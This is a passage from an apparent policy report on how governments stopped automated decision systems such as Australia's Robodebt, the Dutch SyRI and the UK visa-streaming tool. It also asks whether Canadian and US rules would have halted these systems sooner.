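Some systems may never have been classified. Mackler cites records, released through a lawsuit, that show ICE operating about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when only 23 were in the public inventory. The department searched for missing uses later that year, so the gap may since have narrowed. But its July 2026 inventory gave June 2025 as the start date for an ICE translation tool that it had listed in January as not yet deployed. ICE had used the tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the public inventory showed it as in use, so the inventory would not have recorded a shutdown during that time.

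## Systems stopped by courts, regulators and public pressure

The US inventories list retired systems but rarely give a reason, so they are weak evidence that internal rules cause systems to be retired. Other governments have switched off well-known decision systems after lawsuits, official reviews and bad press. These cases show how long a shutdown can take without an effective internal rule, and they provide a way to consider whether the Canadian or American rules would have stopped the systems sooner.

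### A study of 61 cancelled systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues collected 61 cases from Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States in which a public body paused, cancelled or banned an automated decision system. Between February and September 2020, they asked researchers and civil society groups for examples, then searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites. They also studied 12 of the cases in more depth and interviewed 23 people.

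Only 31 of the 61 systems were in use when governments stopped them. Another nine had reached a pilot and three were still in development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive. Many of these covered facial recognition, although some police forces may have tried the technology first.

The table shows what influenced the decisions. Most cases had more than one factor.

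| Factor | Cases |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

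The most common reason given for stopping a system was officials' own doubts about whether it worked, which suggests that outside pressure is not always needed. But an agency may begin to doubt a system only after a newspaper has found its mistakes, and poor results are a less embarrassing reason to give than discrimination. Nine of the 19 cases classed as "legal action" were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing, so at most ten involved a lawsuit or formal complaint.

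Of the 31 systems in use, 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. The other 13 ended without either, though some may have had bad press. An agency can also arrange its own outside check, as the German state of Baden-Württemberg did when it commissioned an independent evaluation of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trialling. The state used the results in deciding not to adopt the system.

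The study's main weakness is that it could include only cancellations the researchers were able to find, and Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. Suppose agencies stop 100 systems after internal reviews and 20 after lawsuits or press campaigns. If a search finds 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, it will find ten internal stops and 18 external ones. Outside pressure would then seem to explain most shutdowns, although it caused only one in six.

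The sample also leaves out systems that survived. If campaigners criticised 300 systems and governments cancelled 26 of them, protest would be a fairly unreliable way to stop one. The study is therefore a good source on how systems can end, but it can't establish how often each method works.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid welfare benefits by comparing the income people had reported with their tax records. It relied heavily on averaging annual income across the year's fortnights, so people who had worked for only part of the year could appear to have hidden income while on benefits. They then had to show that the debt was wrong.

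The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, dates the scheme's pilot to April 2015. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. In January 2017 Mark Gladman, a lawyer at the Department of Human Services, told a colleague that the legal arguments for averaging were "weak". He urged the department to get advice from the government's own solicitor, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

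Some recipients appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. Each decision worked like an override, correcting one person's debt while the department kept using the method for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended a procedure for alerting senior officials to tribunal cases with wider legal significance. It also recommended publishing important first-level decisions, which would let later applicants cite them.

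In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. A government solicitor advised in March that she had a "very good" chance of winning. The department dropped her debt and so avoided a ruling on averaging, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). It kept using the method for another eight months.

In November 2019 the Australian government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. The department could still look for overpayments, but it now needed better evidence than an average. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia in a later government, dates the end of the whole scheme to 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019.

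Ministers and the department could have stopped averaging at any point in those years. The tribunal could only decide individual cases, and the department had put off a Federal Court ruling by giving up one debt. The November announcement came about three years after the heavy criticism of late 2016.

People wrote Robodebt's averaging rule, so M-25-21 would not have covered it, but Canada's directive probably would have. An outside reviewer might have asked before launch how averaging would affect people with irregular earnings. Once the scheme was running, the directive would mainly have added records of a problem that officials already knew about.

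The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with clear routes to review and public access to business rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, but did not expressly include a power to switch a system off. Several oversight inquiries had already failed to end Robodebt, and a new auditor without that power might have failed too.

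### SyRI

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, to choose people and organisations to investigate for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Public bodies asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run a SyRI project. A processor linked their records, replaced names with codes and awarded points for risk indicators. If the total passed a cut-off, government analysts looked at the case more closely and could issue a risk report.

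The law behind SyRI took effect in January 2014. Privacy First, one of the groups that later sued, accuses the government of making only cosmetic changes in response to criticism from its advisory bodies. The groups began their lawsuit on 27 March 2018.

That same month the ministry received an evaluation of a SyRI project in the town of Capelle aan den IJssel. The system had produced 137 risk reports on individuals, which led to 41 addresses. None of the reports was used in the investigations, partly because errors in the data fields had interfered with the matching. The ministry did not publish the evaluation until June 2019. In *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)* (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2019), the state secretary, Tamara van Ark, told parliament that the ministry could have published it by the end of 2018 but lost track of the matter during staff changes.

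On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled for the campaigners. In its judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But it objected that outsiders could not check the indicators, the risk model or how analysts made the final selection, and that each agency judged only whether its own data were necessary, with no independent review of the whole project beforehand. It found a breach of the right to private life and declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect.

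Van Ark decided not to appeal. Her letter to the lower house, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), states that no SyRI projects were running and that nobody had requested one for some time. She wrote that she accepted the judgment partly because SyRI had not proved effective.

The court removed the legal basis of SyRI, a system that agencies had largely stopped using. They had used SyRI or its precursors in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014, but launched only five after the new law. They may have lost interest because of poor results, or they may have been waiting for the judgment. Either way, the ruling prevented them from starting again.

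Ordinary fraud checks and cooperation between agencies continued. Van Ark wanted to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards. A later data-sharing law, in effect since March 2025, covers four existing partnerships dealing with matters such as organised crime and money laundering, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), so it is not a direct replacement.

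The ruling had some effect on other systems. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the Dutch employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems. The tax service stopped using one of its systems while facing investigations by the data protection authority, so the regulator probably contributed to that decision.

Canada's directive would probably have applied to SyRI, because a decision to investigate someone counts as an administrative decision. A published impact assessment and an outside review would have addressed part of the court's objection before launch. It is less clear whether the OMB memos would have covered SyRI. The Dutch state described the model as a simple decision tree, which would fall outside the memos if officials had set all its decision points by hand.

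M-24-10 included a test of benefits against risks, which M-25-21 dropped. If M-24-10 had applied, the Capelle evaluation would have been a good reason under that test to stop the system almost two years before the judgment.

### The UK visa-streaming tool

The UK Home Office introduced a streaming tool in 2015 that rated visa applications green, amber or red by risk. An officer then decided each application. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that applicants from a list of nationalities received a red rating automatically. A nationality could be on the list partly because officers had refused many of its applicants. Since red applications were more likely to be refused, each refusal could help keep the nationality on the list.

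In July 2017, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration warned of confirmation bias in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, meaning that officers might look for evidence that supported the colour rating they had seen. In January and February 2017, the Croydon office approved 96% of green visit applications and 49% of red ones. Officers had a daily target of 75 decisions on green applications or 25 on red ones, which in a seven-hour shift allowed less than six minutes for a green application and about 17 for a red one.

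The red group was supposed to contain weaker applications, so the approval rates do not prove bias. Officers also approved more than 3,000 red applications in those two months, so they could depart from the rating. More troublingly, when inspectors disputed decisions, managers appeared to defend them by citing the colour rating.

The Home Office rejected the inspector's recommendation on confirmation bias, replying that officers assessed every application against the immigration rules, whatever its colour rating. The recommendation concerned wrongly approved green applications rather than unfair refusals, so it did not directly raise discrimination. Having officers decide some applications again without seeing the colour rating could have tested whether it influenced their decisions.

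The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, brought the legal challenge. EIN, an immigration law information service, says their action began in October 2017, while Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* dates the court filing to June 2020. The two dates probably mark different stages of the same dispute. The groups argued that the tool was discriminatory and irrational, and that the Home Office had not carried out a required data protection impact assessment. They cited the inspector's 2017 warning as evidence.

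On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. They denied that the tool was discriminatory. The Home Office stopped using it about two months after the court filing and three years after the inspector's report. No judge had ruled on whether the tool was lawful.

The replacement was at first a manual check. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) describes four criteria, including recent travel to certain countries and a planned stay of less than a month. Applications that met at least three went to a junior officer, and the rest went to a more senior one. The pandemic made this change easier for the Home Office by reducing the number of applications.

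The lawyers had promised to finish the redesign by 30 October 2020, according to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon "racist visa algorithm"*. On 30 October 2021, with a minister's authorisation, the Home Office reintroduced a list of nationalities that could face closer examination. In November 2021 it added a database that automated part of the sorting. Neal thought the new arrangement appeared to comply with equality law, but found that the Home Office still called it "interim" in early 2023.

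In *Visas*, a written answer to parliament, the minister Malhotra (2024) said that neither the old tool nor its replacement used AI. If that is right, M-25-21 would not have covered either of them. Canada's directive would have covered them, because the ratings helped officers make decisions about people. A careful impact assessment might have exposed the feedback between refusals and risk ratings, but the campaigners accused the Home Office of skipping a similar assessment.

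### The three cases compared

The table measures each delay from the first prominent warning described above. Earlier warnings may exist, so the real delays could be longer.

| | Robodebt | SyRI | Visa-streaming tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Pilot in April 2015 | Law in force from January 2014 | 2015 |
| First warning | Public criticism by the end of 2016 | Advisory bodies' criticism by 2014 | Inspector's report in July 2017 |
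| Stop | November 2019 | February 2020, with no projects running | August 2020 |
| Delay after the warning | About three years | About six years | About three years |
| How it ended | Government announcement, amid court action | Court judgment | Home Office decision, before a hearing |
| What followed | Debts required better evidence than an average | Ordinary fraud checks; plans for a new instrument | Manual sorting, then a partly automated system |

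Only the SyRI case ended in a judgment. In the other two cases, the government changed course while facing legal action, and it probably expected to lose or at least wanted to avoid the hearing. A lawsuit can therefore stop a system without a ruling, but other agencies with similar systems then have no precedent to follow. The SyRI judgment influenced other agencies more because it explained what was wrong with the law.

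A judgment may also fail to address a system's main practical fault. The Hague court ruled on privacy and did not decide whether SyRI detected fraud. The ruling against Poland's profiling system likewise did not decide whether that system worked.

### Can internal rules stop a system?

These three cases are famous because campaigners and journalists fought over them, so they may overstate how much outside pressure matters compared with internal rules in stopping systems. An agency that cancels a model after a disappointing test has little reason to announce it, and the public may never have known the model existed. The 12 cancellations in the Redden study during development or after a pilot are probably a small fraction of the real number.

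Official explanations can hide outside pressure as well as internal action. The Home Office said in the statement quoted by BBC News that it had been reviewing the visa tool and would redesign its processes to make them "even more streamlined and secure". Anyone reading only that might have taken the shutdown for a routine improvement.

Canada shows how hard it is to measure the effect of an internal rule. Five of the 12 critical government reviews in the Redden study were Canadian. In 2020, for example, Clearview AI told Canadian privacy regulators that it would stop offering its facial recognition service in the country, in response to their joint investigation. The company did so because of pressure from regulators, not because a department applied the Directive on Automated Decision-Making.

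The study had little chance of finding withdrawals under the directive, because the researchers stopped collecting cases about five months after compliance became mandatory. The federal AI register is not much help either, since it lists a system's status but not the reason a department ended it.

The broad claim is therefore unproven. There is better support for a narrower claim that an internal warning is often not enough to stop a system that is in wide use and that its managers want to keep. In all three cases, an official reviewer or someone inside the government had identified a serious problem well before the system was stopped. The Home Office rejected the warning it received, the Dutch ministry left the Capelle evaluation unpublished for 15 months, and Australia's department kept using averaging after its own lawyer had questioned it.

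A duty to stop would make such warnings harder to ignore, but only if someone outside the programme could enforce it, because the managers who dismissed these warnings might also have signed a waiver or accepted the risk. Outside pressure often depends on internal records. Foxglove's case was stronger because an official inspector had already described how the colours might influence officers. A rule requiring agencies to record and publish such findings can help to stop a system even when the agency takes no action.

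### Undoing past decisions

Switching a system off does not correct the mistakes it has already made. Australia went furthest in correcting them. The law professor Terry Carney reports that the government agreed to refund all 470,000 people whose debts it had calculated by averaging, whether or not they had complained. The government put the cost at A$721 million, including interest and collection fees. At that stage it had not agreed to pay damages for the distress the debts had caused.

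The refunds were possible because the fault was easy to define. The government could cancel any debt based on averaging without first working out what the person had earned in each fortnight. Holding the officials and ministers involved accountable took much longer. In March 2026, more than six years after averaging ended, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its report on six people referred to it.

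The Dutch judgment did much less about SyRI's past use. The campaigners had asked the Hague District Court to order the destruction of all personal data collected for SyRI, but the court rejected the request as too general. The SyRI rules already required officials to delete most of the data within two years. Deletion protects privacy, but it can make mistakes harder to trace. When a member of parliament asked how many deliberate violations the Capelle project had found, the government replied that it had already destroyed the data.

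The Home Office denied that its tool was discriminatory, so by its own account it had no reason to reopen refusals. Neal's history of the change describes new ways to sort future applications and mentions no review of old ones. If the later nationality list drew on refusals made while the tool was in use, the old ratings could have kept affecting applicants after the shutdown.

A review of past refusals could have started with the roughly 3,300 visit applications rated red that Croydon refused in January and February 2017. At the office's target of 25 a day, one officer could have re-decided all of them in about 132 working days, or a random sample of 500 in 20. The officer should not see the original rating. The Home Office would also have to decide what to offer people who had missed a wedding or a funeral. A new visa would come too late for them, but the Home Office could still refund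 the £87 fee and correct their records.

Neither the Canadian directive's 2023 text nor M-25-21 expressly requires an agency to find and reopen every decision affected by a fault. Both rely on people to challenge the decisions made about them. An agency could therefore meet its duty to stop using a faulty system while thousands of people continue to repay debts they never owed.
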